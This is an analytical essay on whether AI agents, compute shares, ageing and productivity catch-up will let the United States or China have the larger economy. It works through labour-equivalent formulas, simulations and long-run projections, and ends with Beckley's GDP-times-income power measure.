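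Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that AI chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at a time. Agents can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so they would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million employees. The United States has about 164 million workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which would supply as many hours as 8 billion employees.

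These figures count hours rather than work done, and delays in building data centres could mean they are reached later. Still, AI inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). If OpenAI's capacity grew as fast as the world's inference capacity, it would rise from 7 million digital workers in October 2025 to 54 million about 16 months later.

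### When American labour would overtake Chinese labour

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counted 163.6 million employed Americans in October 2026, and China has 725 million workers. Suppose that the two countries' digital workers are split 7 to 1, like their AI compute, and that each produces as much as an average American worker. If the United States has D million digital workers, its labour overtakes China's when

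163.6 + D > 725 × q + D ÷ 7

where q is the weight given to each Chinese worker. Solving for D gives

D > (725 × q − 163.6) × 7 ÷ 6

| Weight for each Chinese worker | q | American digital workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount only | 1 | 655 million |
| Output per worker at PPP, 2024 | 0.29 | 54 million |
| Output per worker at PPP, 2026 | 0.31 | 71 million |
| Output per worker at market rates, 2026 | 0.15 | none |

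China's 725 million workers are 29% as productive as American workers, so they produce as much as 210 million Americans. Weighting workers by productivity therefore reduces the gap the United States has to make up from 561 million workers to 47 million. If productivity is measured at market exchange rates, the United States is already ahead.

The split of digital workers matters much less. With a ratio of 5 to 1, the threshold at a weight of 0.29 would rise from 54 million to 58 million. If China had no digital workers, the threshold would fall only to 47 million.

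If 72% of the agents in Epoch AI's estimate ran in the United States, they would work as many hours as about 100 to 500 million full-time employees. That is above both PPP thresholds but below the headcount threshold. But developers also need chips for training and research. In estimating revenue, Li and Bye conservatively assume that only 20% of compute serves paying customers. On that assumption, the American figure would be 20 to 100 million, so it might or might not reach 54 million by the end of 2027.

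### Tasks that only people can do

So far the example lets a digital worker replace a person at any task. Suppose instead that AI can do only a share s of the work, that people must do the rest, and that the economy always needs the two kinds of work in the same proportions. A country with L workers and D digital workers then produces

output = the smaller of (L + D) and L ÷ (1 − s)

measured in what one worker produces without AI. Take a company with 100 employees where AI can do 20% of the work. Each digital worker it adds frees an employee for the other 80%, so at first output rises as if the company had hired another person. With 25 digital workers, all 100 employees are doing the work that AI can't do, and output has reached its limit of 125. A 26th digital worker adds nothing.

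The table applies this to both countries. It gives the United States as many digital workers as the country can use, gives China one-seventh as many, and weights Chinese workers at 29%.

| Share of work AI can do | Digital workers the US can use | US output | China's output | US relative to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 million | 182 | 213 | 85% |
| 20% | 41 million | 205 | 216 | 95% |
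| 25% | 55 million | 218 | 218 | 100% |
| 30% | 70 million | 234 | 220 | 106% |
| 50% | 164 million | 327 | 234 | 140% |

Output is measured by the number of American workers, in millions, who would be needed to produce it without AI. If AI can do less than about 25% of the work, the United States cannot overtake China no matter how many chips it has.

When s is above 25%, the American lead depends on China's shortage of compute. Both countries' limits rise by the same factor, 1 ÷ (1 − s), so China would again be nearly 30% ahead if it had all the AI it could use. At s = 50%, China would need about 210 million digital workers to reach that point.

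The same formula counts against Rogoff's argument. Each extra person raises the limit by 1 ÷ (1 − s), which is more than one. When AI can do half of all work, a country with plenty of AI gains twice as much from another worker as it would without AI, because that worker lets it put another digital worker to use. A large population stops being valuable for production only when AI can do nearly all work, and output then depends mainly on chips, robots and energy. Even then, extra people would not lower output, although they would consume part of it.

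Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, because people can buy more of what AI makes cheaper, such as software, and less of other things, such as haircuts. If customers always spent the same share s of their money on work that AI can do, additional digital workers would keep adding to output, but by less and less. At s = 20%, doubling their number beyond the limit would raise output by about 15%. The United States would then overtake China at 57 million digital workers, whereas under fixed proportions it never would. The actual effect probably lies between the two cases, because cheap software is a poor substitute for care, housing or food.

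#### Physical work

AI that runs only on computers can do little of the work on farms, in factories or on building sites. About 39% of Chinese workers are in farming or manufacturing, compared with roughly 10% of Americans, so the share of work AI can do (s) is probably lower in China until robots improve. If AI could do 50% of American work and 35% of Chinese work, the two economies would be about equal in size once both had all the AI they could use. China could therefore lose the lead because of its mix of jobs, even without a shortage of chips.

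#### Reliability

An agent that makes a small number of mistakes per hour will often fail at a long task. *Agent economics* cites a 2025 analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that success falls exponentially with length:

chance of success = 2^(−t ÷ h)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is one hour, the agent succeeds at 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. It would need 16 attempts on average to complete a four-hour task, so it saves money only if each attempt costs less than a sixteenth of a person's pay for the task, before adding the cost of checking the results.

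Lower prices therefore extend the range of tasks only slowly. If attempts become ten times cheaper, the longest task worth giving to an agent grows by 3.3h, or just over three hours in this example. Doubling h doubles the length of that task. *Agent economics* argues that a much longer h requires a breakthrough that some researchers place 5 to 20 years away. But newer models already finish far longer tasks than the 2025 models did, so the limit is rising faster than that timeline implies.

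*Expenditure on Agents* (2026) observes that current agents mostly either do a task more cheaply than a person or can't do it at all. A company can solve many problems at low cost and then gain almost nothing by spending more on agents. Large numbers of agents are also hard to coordinate. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that even millions of automated researchers might make limited progress if nobody can divide their work and combine the results.

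#### Weak demand

Some digital workers may go unused. Leading AI companies' revenue has been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate would reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Selling 20% of the new compute at current prices would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion, according to Li and Bye. On these figures, customers would buy only a fifth to two-fifths of the agent hours on offer unless prices fell.

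Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 13 each year. At that rate, the same hours would sell for only $0.2 to $0.4 trillion a year later, unless customers moved to better models. Lower prices would lead people to use more AI, but nobody knows how much more. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* notes that demand depends on what future models can do and how fast people adopt them, and that both are hard to forecast.

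### How much work AI can do now

No one has measured s directly, and the available figures give only loose bounds. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models alone could make about 15% of American work tasks much faster, and that software built on them could raise the share to around half. AI cannot necessarily do these tasks without a person, though, and the estimate was based on judgements about job descriptions rather than trials.

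Tests of actual computer work suggest that model ability is no longer the main obstacle on short tasks. In early 2026 the best agent completed 72.7% of the tasks in OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary desktop software, compared with 72.4% for people. But agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, and each step took longer as the task went on.

AI can do much more work than it is currently used for. In a 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. The survey did not measure how much work had moved to AI. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had only small and mixed effects on the American labour market so far.

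AI already seems able to do well over 10% of American work and could soon be able to do more than 25%, since about 100 million Americans have knowledge jobs. Most companies have not yet reorganised their work around AI, so it adds much less to output than it could.

### Who gets the gain

#### Rented and shared models

The location of the chips does not determine which country benefits. In Epoch AI's 2025 example, debugging a program costs $50 to $100 if a software engineer spends an hour on it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 does it. If a German company pays an American AI company $5 for work worth $75, the $5 adds to American GDP, and the German company and its customers gain the other $70.

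Counting digital workers by location credits all $75 to the United States. If half of the digital workers in American data centres served customers in foreign countries other than China, and the fees were negligible, the United States would need 131 million digital workers, instead of 54 million, to overtake China.

Models spread even more easily than rented chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes China's AI industry as heavily open-weight (its models are free to download). Any country with chips, including the United States, can run these models, so better Chinese models narrow China's gap with the United States less than they would if only Chinese companies could use them.

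#### Robots

Rogoff expected automation to weaken China's advantage in manufacturing and to let the United States raise factory output without adding many jobs. But a country that makes robots can get them sooner and more cheaply, and China installs more than half of the world's new factory robots. The National Bureau of Statistics of China reports that Chinese firms made 773,000 industrial robots in 2025, 28% more than the year before. Its definition must be broader than that of the International Federation of Robotics, whose figures imply only about 600,000 installations worldwide.

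Equitable Growth's *To what extent is Shenzhen already the leading global microscale hardware community* made this objection soon after Rogoff's column appeared, arguing that first-rate communities of engineers are hard to build and that China seemed to be building one in Shenzhen, its main electronics centre. The objection has become stronger since. If AI learns to control general-purpose robots, s will rise most in physical work, which employs a larger share of workers in China than in the United States. China also has the factories to make the robots. The robots would still need chips, though probably far fewer than data centres do.

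#### A larger workforce to equip

Cheap AI could also help China more because China has more workers to equip. If 10% of the 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents ran in China, they would work as many hours as 800 million people, equivalent to slightly more than one digital assistant per Chinese worker. China's share of new chips may well be smaller than 10%. If it were 4%, the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's, China would still have nearly one assistant for every two workers.

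The United States, with 72% of the agents, would have about 35 assistants per worker. The first assistant surely adds more than the thirty-fifth, so the countries' gains from AI would differ much less than the amount of AI they had. This conclusion depends on cheap models being good enough for most jobs.

Less skilled workers may gain more from AI assistants. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found in 2023 that an AI tool raised the output of customer-support staff by 14% on average and by 34% among novices, because it suggested what experienced colleagues would have written. If workers in poorer countries gained in the same way, AI would help China catch up with the United States.

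That effect may fade as AI becomes more independent. Princeton (2025) summarises a talk by the economist Eduard Talamàs, whose model predicts that AI which cannot work on its own helps the least knowledgeable workers most, while AI which can helps the most knowledgeable. This is because autonomous agents do the novice's job, and an expert can direct many of them. American workers have more schooling on average than Chinese workers, so the shift from assistants to agents probably favours the United States.

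### A simulation of AI agents in both economies

Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, simulated both economies over 20 years and reached a conclusion more favourable to China. In one version AI is a tool that raises what people produce. In another it produces independently, using part of the country's capital:

output = φ(H) × N^α × [(1 − ω) × R]^(1−α) + φ(A) × A^α × [ω × R × (1 + g)]^(1−α)

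N is the number of workers, A is the number of AI agents and R is the capital stock. AI uses a share ω of the capital. The weight on labour, α, is about 0.6. The efficiency of people is φ(H) and that of agents is φ(A), while g is an improvement in AI that rises over time to 20%.

| Assumption | China | United States | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 770 million | 159 million | Employment in 2019 |
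| AI agents at the start | 149.5 million | 44.5 million | Estimates of people using AI at work |
| Agents added per year | 5 million | 1.5 million | Assumed, at the same percentage rate |
| Efficiency of agents, φ(A) | 483 | 688 | GDP in 2019 that the model doesn't credit to people |

The United States has the larger output for all 20 years, whether AI is a tool or produces independently, but China's output grows faster when AI produces independently. Qian and Liu conclude that China could narrow the gap and, under some conditions, overtake the United States. They also test whether agents become more useful as their number grows, but this effect adds less than 1% to either country's output.

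The main problem is the number of agents. Qian and Liu count people who use AI, so China's lead of 3.4 to 1 mostly reflects its larger population. They do not limit the number of agents by compute, although a compute limit would favour the United States. They cite a Chinese white paper that gives China 39% of the world's "intelligent computing" and the United States 31%, but their equation does not use these figures, which are far from Epoch AI's estimates. They also assume that the number of agents grows each year by about 3% of its starting level, while the world's capacity to run agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year.

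The estimate of agents' efficiency is also poorly founded. Qian and Liu estimate how productive people were in 2010, apply that to the capital stock of 2019, and attribute the rest of 2019 GDP to AI. Their formula implies that AI produced about 40% of China's GDP and 30% of America's in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. That output came from ordinary growth in productivity and employment, and part of it was inflation.

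In the scenarios where China does best, much of the result follows directly from Qian and Liu's assumptions. They assume that the efficiency of Chinese agents rises towards the American level while the American level stays constant. They also assume faster growth in China's agents because its installations of industrial robots accelerated between 2014 and 2023, but that acceleration has little bearing on software.

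Their distinction between AI as a tool and AI as a producer is still useful. People have to operate a tool, so a larger workforce can use more of it. Independent agents need only chips and other capital, so the result depends on which country has that capital. In Qian and Liu's equation, China's output at the start of the simulation is about 88% of America's if AI uses 15% of capital in both countries. It would be about 46% if the same 194 million agents were divided 7 to 1 in America's favour.

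## Projections that combine ageing, catch-up and automation

China's economy, measured at purchasing power parity, will probably peak at about one and a half times the size of the American one before 2050, then shrink relative to it as China's workforce declines. The most detailed projection to 2100 has the two economies about equal in that year. In the same model, the American economy is about 50% larger than China's in 2100 if AI transforms production, and China's is about 70% larger if the United States stops all immigration.

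### Catch-up with fewer workers

*Revising down the rise of China*, a 2022 study by Roland Rajah and Alyssa Leng for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses growth accounting to project China's growth to 2050. It treats housing and public infrastructure separately from business capital because they add less to output per yuan invested.

| | Around 2021 | Assumption to 2050 |
|---|---|---|
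| Workforce | already shrinking | falls 0.8% a year |
| Housing investment | 14% of GDP at its peak | falls to 4% |
| Public investment | 16% of GDP | falls to 8% by 2030 |
| All investment | 43% of GDP | averages 33% |
| TFP growth | 1.3% a year | averages 1% a year |

On these assumptions, China's growth slows to about 3% a year by 2030 and 2% by 2040. For growth to average 5%, TFP would have to rise by 2.3% a year for three decades, even with more business investment and faster gains in schooling. TFP last grew that fast before the 2008 financial crisis. The study describes its assumptions as fairly optimistic because they leave out restrictions on Chinese access to foreign technology. It estimates that losing the benefits of research done abroad could cost China 6% to 8% of GDP by 2050.

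The Lowy Institute's *China relative to the US*, a chart of the same projection, gives yearly results at PPP.

| China relative to the US | 2020 | 2026 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 115% | 135% | 146% | 139% |
| GDP per head | 26% | 32% | 37% | 41% |
| GDP per worker | 31% | 38% | 46% | 52% |

China's lead peaks at 146% in the mid-2030s. After that, its output per worker still grows faster than America's, but not fast enough to make up for the falling number of workers.

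The per-worker figures are too high to compare directly with the 29% used earlier, because they imply about 3.6 Chinese workers for each American in 2026, while employment data show 4.4. Given the UN's projected working-age populations for 2050, China would need output per worker of only about 43% of the American level for its economy to reach 139% of the size of America's.

The projection of total GDP has held up well so far. It put China at 135% of the American level in 2026, and the IMF now puts it at 137%. However, better price data have raised the estimate of China's starting point since 2022. The projection had China's GDP relative to America's growing by 15% from 2021 to 2026, and the official figures show about 12%. Although the forecast seemed pessimistic about China in 2022, it slightly overestimated how fast China would gain on the United States, partly because the American economy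 grew faster than expected.

Business Today (2026) reports that China also stops catching up with the United States by mid-century in the OECD's newer scenarios, but could do better by adopting AI and robots faster than the United States does. According to Guillemette's *New OECD long-run scenarios focus on the trade-off between carbon mitigation* (2025), China remains the world's largest economy until India passes it in the mid-2060s.

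### Forecasts at market exchange rates

Forecasts at market exchange rates have been much less accurate. In 2021 the IMF expected China's GDP to reach almost 90% of America's by 2026, and the Lowy Institute expected China to overtake America by about 2030. The actual figure for 2026 is 66%. Most of the error came from prices and the exchange rate. The study had warned that China's economy might peak at about 90% of the American level if its relative prices did not rise.

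Other forecasters have also moved the date back. A Carnegie Endowment report (2008) projected that China's economy would overtake America's well before mid-century. By late 2022 Goldman Sachs expected this to happen around 2035 (Ji, *China GDP to surpass US around 2035, years later than previously expected*). In 2023 BNN Bloomberg reported a Bloomberg Economics forecast that China might never establish a lasting lead. In a forecast on FXStreet (2024), a bank moved the date from 2032 to 2042.

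The latest forecasts have China's GDP overtaking that of the United States around mid-century. In the 2025 edition of its *World Economic League Table*, the London forecasting firm Cebr did not expect this to happen within 15 years. In the 2026 edition Cebr expects it by 2045, mainly because it has become more pessimistic about the United States. Anadolu Agency's *World's largest economies* shows a December 2026 projection by the think tank BRICS+ Thinking, in which China takes the lead by 2050 with a GDP of $46.9 trillion. That amount must be in constant prices, because with ordinary growth and inflation American GDP would pass it in about 2035.

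A rough calculation shows what such dates require. If relative prices and the exchange rate stay the same, China has to outgrow the United States by a total of about 50%:

years = ln(1 ÷ 0.66) ÷ 0.02 ≈ 21

If China's economy kept growing two percentage points faster than America's, roughly its present lead, it would be as large as America's in about 2047. But the Lowy projection shows that lead disappearing in the late 2030s. A forecast that China will overtake America by 2050 must therefore assume either that Chinese growth declines much more slowly than Lowy projects or that the yuan strengthens.

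### What a technology tie would give China

Weinberg argues in *A U.S.-China tech tie is a big win for China* that China could have a much larger economy than the United States just by spreading existing technology through its workforce, even without better technology. China will have more than three times as many people as the United States for decades, so reaching two-thirds of American output per person would make its economy twice the size of the American economy. Weinberg considers two to three times the size possible.

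The argument depends on timing, because China's lead in working-age population is shrinking. China is projected to have 3.2 times as many working-age people as the United States in 2050 and 2.0 times as many in 2075. The table multiplies these ratios by four paths for output per worker.

| Chinese output per worker, starting from 29% of the US level in 2024 | China's GDP relative to the US, 2050 | 2075 |
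|---|---|---|
| Stays at 29% | 93% | 58% |
| Closes 2% of the remaining gap each year | 153% | 128% |
| Grows 2.5 points a year faster throughout | 178% | 208% |
| Equals the American level | 320% | 200% |

The second row uses Barro's estimate of how quickly countries usually converge, and its results are close to the Lowy projection. For China's economy to be twice as large as America's in 2050, its output per worker would have to reach about 63% of the American level, which means growing three percentage points a year faster than America's from 2024. To be twice as large in 2075, China would need the same output per worker as America.

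Chinese workers have less capital and schooling than American workers, so matching American TFP would raise China's output per worker to only about 57% of the American level, using the factor estimates given earlier. If Chinese firms then invested until their capital per dollar of output returned to its current level, output per worker would reach about 90%. China's economy would then be 1.8 to 2.9 times the size of America's in 2050, close to Weinberg's range, but only 1.1 to 1.8 times the size in 2075.

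China would find it very hard to match American TFP by 2050. Its TFP would have to grow about 2.6 percentage points a year faster than America's, while from 2020 to 2024 the difference was about 0.1 points. China could match America in leading technologies much more easily than across the whole economy. Its best AI models are only months behind, but its average TFP is about half the American level.

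Japan's experience is a warning that catch-up can stall well short of the American level of productivity. Japanese output per hour was only 73% of that level in 2000, and the share has fallen since. Some industries had world-class firms, but the rest of the economy did not reach the same standard. Weinberg rejects the comparison with China because Japan had far fewer people than the United States and, in his view, had already reached the technological frontier when it stalled. The productivity gap casts doubt on the second reason.

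Weinberg thinks AI automation leaves his conclusion unchanged. He reasons that the larger population still matters if people keep their jobs, and that leadership in AI matters even more if they don't. But in the second case, equal technology would no longer automatically give China an advantage, because output would depend more on capital than on the number of workers.

### A model of ageing, saving and automation

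Benzell and colleagues combine ageing, catch-up and automation in one model. It divides the world into 17 regions, two of which are China and the United States. In each region people are born, work, save, retire and die, with births, deaths and migration following UN projections. Economists call this an overlapping-generations model because people of all ages live in it at the same time. A country's age structure matters for growth because workers save and retired people spend their savings, which affects how much capital the country can finance.

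Firms in each region produce output from capital and three kinds of labour:

output = A × K^α × L₁^β₁ × L₂^β₂ × L₃^β₃

This is the Cobb-Douglas function from earlier, where A is again TFP, but it has separate terms for low-, middle- and high-skilled workers. Capital moves between regions until it earns the same after-tax return everywhere. Workers move between regions only as set out in the UN's migration figures.

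China catches up because its TFP grows faster, rising from 37% of the American level in 2017 to 76% in 2100. This path is based on long-run growth projections that the economists Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson made in 2019.

Automation raises α, the share of income that goes to capital, and shifts the rest towards highly skilled workers. Benzell and colleagues model three scenarios. In the baseline, the American capital share rises from 34% in 2017 to 37% in 2050, continuing the trend since 1980. It reaches 44% with "accelerating" AI and 60% with "transformative" AI. These scenarios are assumptions about how production might change, and AI does not raise TFP in any of them.

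#### Why cheap labour delays automation

Each region uses either the latest automated technology or its 2017 technology, whichever produces more. For example, a machine that does one worker's job might cost $20,000 a year everywhere, because capital moves freely. A firm that pays each worker $50,000 a year would save $30,000 by installing it. A firm that pays $10,000 would lose $10,000, so it waits until wages rise or machines become cheaper.

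In the model, the same logic works through capital per worker. Based on data from French factories, Benzell and colleagues assume that raising the capital share by one percentage point raised output by 0.3% in the United States in 2017, with the same inputs. For a country whose capital per worker is k times that American level, their equation implies roughly

change in output, in % = 0.3 + ln(k)

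if there is only one kind of labour and no extra capital flows in. The result is positive only if k is above about 0.74. With China's capital per worker at 40% of the American level, output would fall by 0.6%. Automated methods need a lot of equipment, and a country that has little of it gets more from using many workers.

A region that automates attracts extra capital, but faster automation also makes capital more expensive. In the baseline, the world return on capital falls to 2.8% by 2050 because ageing populations have saved a great deal. With transformative AI, it is 7.4% because American firms and other early adopters compete for the same savings.

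The United States adopts the new technology in 2018 in every version. China adopts it in 2024 in the baseline, 2037 with accelerating AI and 2042 with transformative AI. India does not adopt it before 2100.

### Results for 2100

| Version of the model | China's share of world GDP, 2100 | US share | China relative to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN's 2017 population projection | 25.6% | 11.2% | 228% |
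| UN's 2024 projection (baseline) | 14.9% | 14.4% | 104% |
| Baseline with accelerating AI | 16.0% | 16.7% | 96% |
| Baseline with transformative AI | 16.9% | 25.3% | 67% |
| Baseline without US immigration from 2025 | 15.9% | 9.2% | 173% |
| Baseline with lower fertility everywhere | 11.3% | 16.5% | 68% |

Replacing the 2017 population projection with the 2024 one lowers China's projected GDP in 2100 by 48%, from $218 trillion to $115 trillion in 2017 prices. It also halves the number of Chinese people aged 25 to 54 in that year, from 340 million to 170 million. Output per worker hardly changes, so nearly all of the reduction in GDP comes from having fewer workers.

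China's position in the baseline is the product of two large changes that almost cancel.

| Baseline | 2017 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese aged 25 to 54 for each American | 4.96 | 3.19 | 1.16 |
| Output per person aged 25 to 54, relative to the US | 20% | 42% | 90% |
| China's GDP relative to the US | 101% | 135% | 104% |

The fertility run assumes half a child fewer per woman than the UN's main projection. Lower fertility hurts China much more than the United States, which continues to gain workers from immigration. Chinese fertility was probably about 0.9 children per woman in 2025, already below the UN's figure, so the actual outcome may fall between this run and the baseline. The UN calls its long-range projections for China "more uncertain", according to ThePrint.

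The model's starting point for China may be too low. It treats the two economies as about equal in 2017, while the revised price data put China 5% ahead. Its China-to-US ratio for 2050 is also slightly below the IMF's estimate for 2026. If official figures are right, China has gained faster since 2017 than the model's average growth rates imply, and its position in later decades could be stronger than the baseline shows.

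#### A problem with the older American population figure

The rise in the American share from 11.2% to 14.4% is less reliable than the fall in China's, because the paper's figures for the American population are inconsistent. In the run with the 2017 projection, the United States has 374 million people in 2100, but another table in the paper lists the UN's 2017 projection for that year as 447.5 million. The UN lowered its American projection by 6% between 2017 and 2024, yet the American population in the model is 12% higher in the run with the 2024 projection.

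How much this matters depends on how Benzell and colleagues set American productivity. If they matched a forecast of output per head, using the correct population would raise the older American share to about 13% and leave the baseline unchanged. If they matched a forecast of total GDP, they compensated for the missing people by setting productivity per American too high. Correcting that would lower the American share in the baseline to about 12%, and China's economy would be roughly a quarter larger than America's in 2100.

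### Headcount and technology

Combining both population projections with both technologies separates the effects of headcount and AI.

| China's GDP relative to the US | 2050, baseline technology | 2050, transformative AI | 2100, baseline technology | 2100, transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN's 2017 population projection | 147% | 63% | 228% | 145% |
| UN's 2024 population projection | 135% | 59% | 104% | 67% |

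In 2100, the population revision reduces China's size relative to the United States by about 54% under either technology assumption, and transformative AI reduces it by about 36% under either population projection. Together they lower it from 228% to 67%. On a logarithmic scale, population accounts for about 65% of this fall and technology for 35%. If the older projection used an American population of 447.5 million, population would account for closer to 60%.

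By 2050, however, technology accounts for about 90% of the change, because most of the people who will be working then have already been born. AI has its effect much sooner because capital can move within years.

Much of the American gain by 2050 comes at the expense of other countries. Transformative AI adds $41.5 trillion to American GDP in that year, but only $6.4 trillion to world GDP. Investment that would have gone to China and other regions goes to the United States instead, and China's GDP is 17% lower than in the baseline. By 2100 the world has built up much more capital, and China's GDP is 39% higher than without the faster automation.

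### How much depends on American immigration

Without immigration from 2025, the American population in the model peaks at 347 million in 2035 and falls to 268 million in 2100, compared with 421 million in the baseline. American GDP is 12% below the baseline in 2050 and 39% below it in 2100. The GDP shortfall is slightly larger than the population shortfall because most immigrants arrive at working age.

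Zero immigration for 75 years is an extreme assumption, but actual immigration has so far been closer to zero than to the baseline. The UN assumes about 1.3 million net arrivals a year, while estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from a net gain of a few hundred thousand people to a net loss. In its 2025 forecasts, the OECD named the drop in net immigration as one reason for slower American growth. If immigration settled at half the rate the UN assumes, the American share of world GDP in 2100 would probably be about 12%.

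The model does not combine zero immigration with transformative AI. But when capital is mobile, output is roughly proportional to the number of workers, so the two effects should multiply. China's economy would then be about 10% larger than America's in 2100, despite the American advantage in technology. Over a century, immigration policy could therefore affect the ranking as much as transformative AI does.

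In the experiment, people who would have moved to the United States disappear from the model instead of working in their home countries, a flaw that Benzell and colleagues acknowledge. This exaggerates the loss to world output but has little effect on the comparison with China, which supplies only a small part of American immigration.

### Testing the model's assumptions

#### A lasting American edge

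The model assumes that Chinese TFP is still a quarter below the American level in 2100. A gap in TFP has a magnified effect because capital moves to where it is most productive. If capital earns the same return everywhere, output per worker is proportional to

A^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

With a capital share of 40%, the exponent is about 1.7. With transformative AI and a capital share of 60%, it is 2.5, so the same difference in TFP puts China at a greater disadvantage.

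If China's TFP equalled America's in 2100, China's output would be multiplied by about 1.6 in the baseline and 2.0 with transformative AI. Its economy would then be about 1.65 times the size of America's in the baseline and about 1.35 times with transformative AI. The model's finding of long-run American dominance therefore requires both transformative AI and a lasting American lead in productivity.

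Some lasting gap is plausible, since few large countries have matched American productivity. But the size of the gap is based on past growth patterns and is weak evidence of which country will make better use of AI. *How China can muddle through to superpower status* (Bland, 2026) presents the opposing view that China's economic and technological strength could make it a superpower without equal by 2036, despite its structural problems. The projection model also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up research, which could widen the gap if the leading country kept its discoveries to itself or narrow it if they spread quickly.

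#### Free movement of capital

The United States depends heavily on foreign savings in the model. In 2050 it uses $220 trillion of capital, while its residents own $100 trillion. The difference is about 2.6 times its GDP that year. Actual net foreign claims on the country were about 0.9 times GDP at the end of 2024. By 2100 foreigners finance more than half of the capital in the United States, and Chinese savers keep about a third of their wealth abroad.

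Such flows would require money to move between the two countries much more freely than it does now. China limits how much money its residents can take out of the country, and the American government blocks some Chinese investments. Chinese savings could still help the United States indirectly, by financing projects in third countries whose investors then buy American assets.

Closing borders to capital would favour China in the baseline. If each country could use only the capital its residents own in 2100, China's output would be about 17% higher and America's 25% lower, making China's economy about 1.6 times the size of America's. The true effect would be smaller, because higher returns would encourage Americans to save more. With transformative AI, the United States would lose more, since its early boom relies on foreign capital.

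Free movement of capital also means that GDP doesn't show who receives the income. In the baseline, China has 15.6% of world income in 2100 and the United States has 13.6%. This gap is wider than the gap in GDP because China earns returns on its foreign investments.

#### Slow Chinese adoption

China's robot purchases don't fit well with a delay until 2042. Chinese factories already install about as many robots per worker as American ones, despite much lower wages. Robots may cost less in China, and some do work that people can't do precisely enough. Wages in the best factories are also well above the national average. The model has each country use a single technology, so it can't represent an economy with both highly automated car plants and workshops full of manual workers.

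Low wages should delay the use of AI software even less. If Chinese wages are a fifth of American wages, AI has to become five times cheaper before it pays to use it for the same task in China. At the 13-fold yearly fall in AI prices that Epoch AI estimates, that would take

ln(5) ÷ ln(13) ≈ 0.63 years

or about eight months. The delay would be longer for tasks that also need expensive machines, whose prices fall much more slowly.

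A shortage of chips could slow China's adoption of AI for longer than low wages do, even where AI would be profitable at Chinese wages. The model doesn't account for this because it leaves out export controls and treats capital as a single good that any country can buy. The delay would last until China could make or buy enough chips, which might happen well before or well after 2042.

Earlier adoption by China would change the results for 2050 much more than those for 2100. With transformative AI, China's economy is 59% as large as America's in 2050, eight years after China adopts the technology. In 2100, nearly six decades after adoption, it is still only 67% as large, mainly because of China's lower TFP and smaller workforce.

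## How much of its output a state can use

The best-known measure that allows for the cost of supporting a large population puts China's power at about 46% of the American level at PPP and 10% at market exchange rates. This measure probably exaggerates that cost. At PPP, China already spends almost as much as the United States on research and about two-thirds as much on its armed forces, even though it devotes only half as large a share of its GDP to defence.

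### What is left after costs

Beckley (2018) argues in *The power of nations* that scholars overrate poor, populous countries because they add up wealth and weapons without subtracting the costs of policing, protecting and serving the people. A village that eats nearly all the food it grows adds to GDP but leaves the government little to spend on ships or laboratories. Beckley also subtracts waste in production, such as pollution and support for loss-making firms.

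No country publishes accounts that list all these costs, so Beckley uses a simple proxy:

power = GDP × GDP per person

GDP represents the size of a country's resources. GDP per person indicates how much people produce beyond what they need, and Beckley also uses it as a rough guide to how efficient a country's military is.

Because GDP per person is GDP divided by population, the formula is the same as

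power = GDP² ÷ population

For a given GDP, doubling the population therefore halves the score. Suppose two countries each produce $10 trillion a year, one with 100 million people and the other with 200 million. GDP per person is $100,000 in the smaller country and $50,000 in the larger one, so the larger country scores half as much.

The formula also raises the output per person China needs to match the United States. China has 4.1 times as many people, so its GDP equals America's when its output per person is 1 ÷ 4.1, or 24%, of the American level. To equal America's score, it needs 1 ÷ √4.1, or 49%. The actual figure at PPP is 33%, so China's GDP is larger than America's but its score is lower.

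Under the formula, an extra person raises a country's score only if they produce more than half the national average. This is hard to accept, because a farmer who produces 40% of the average and lives on 20% leaves a surplus that the state could tax, yet adding that farmer lowers the score.

### Britain and China in the nineteenth century

Beckley's historical examples include China's defeats by Britain, starting with the First Opium War of 1839–42. China had a much larger economy and army than Britain. But most of its roughly 400 million people lived close to subsistence, and from 1850 to 1864 the government was also fighting the Taiping Rebellion, one of the deadliest civil wars in history. The government had little left to pay for modern ships and guns.

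The table applies the formula to estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

| China relative to Britain | 1820 | 1850 | 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 6.3 times | 3.9 times | 1.9 times |
| GDP per person | 35% | 26% | 17% |
| GDP × GDP per person | 2.2 times | 1.0 times | 0.3 times |

The formula matches the military outcome much better than GDP does, but on these figures Britain won the first war before its score had caught up with China's. Newer estimates of British incomes are higher, which would mean its score caught up earlier. Part of Britain's advantage came from steam gunboats and better artillery, which average income reflects only loosely.

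### Tests against past conflicts

Beckley tested how well the formula predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years. It was more accurate than gross measures, the most common of which are GDP and the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). CINC averages a country's share of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. The index favours populous industrial countries, and by this measure China passed the United States in the 1990s.

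Beckley also looked at recent studies in leading journals that use a measure of power to explain things such as when countries go to war. In most of them, his measure fitted the data better than the study's own. This supports the formula, but a better fit to past data doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

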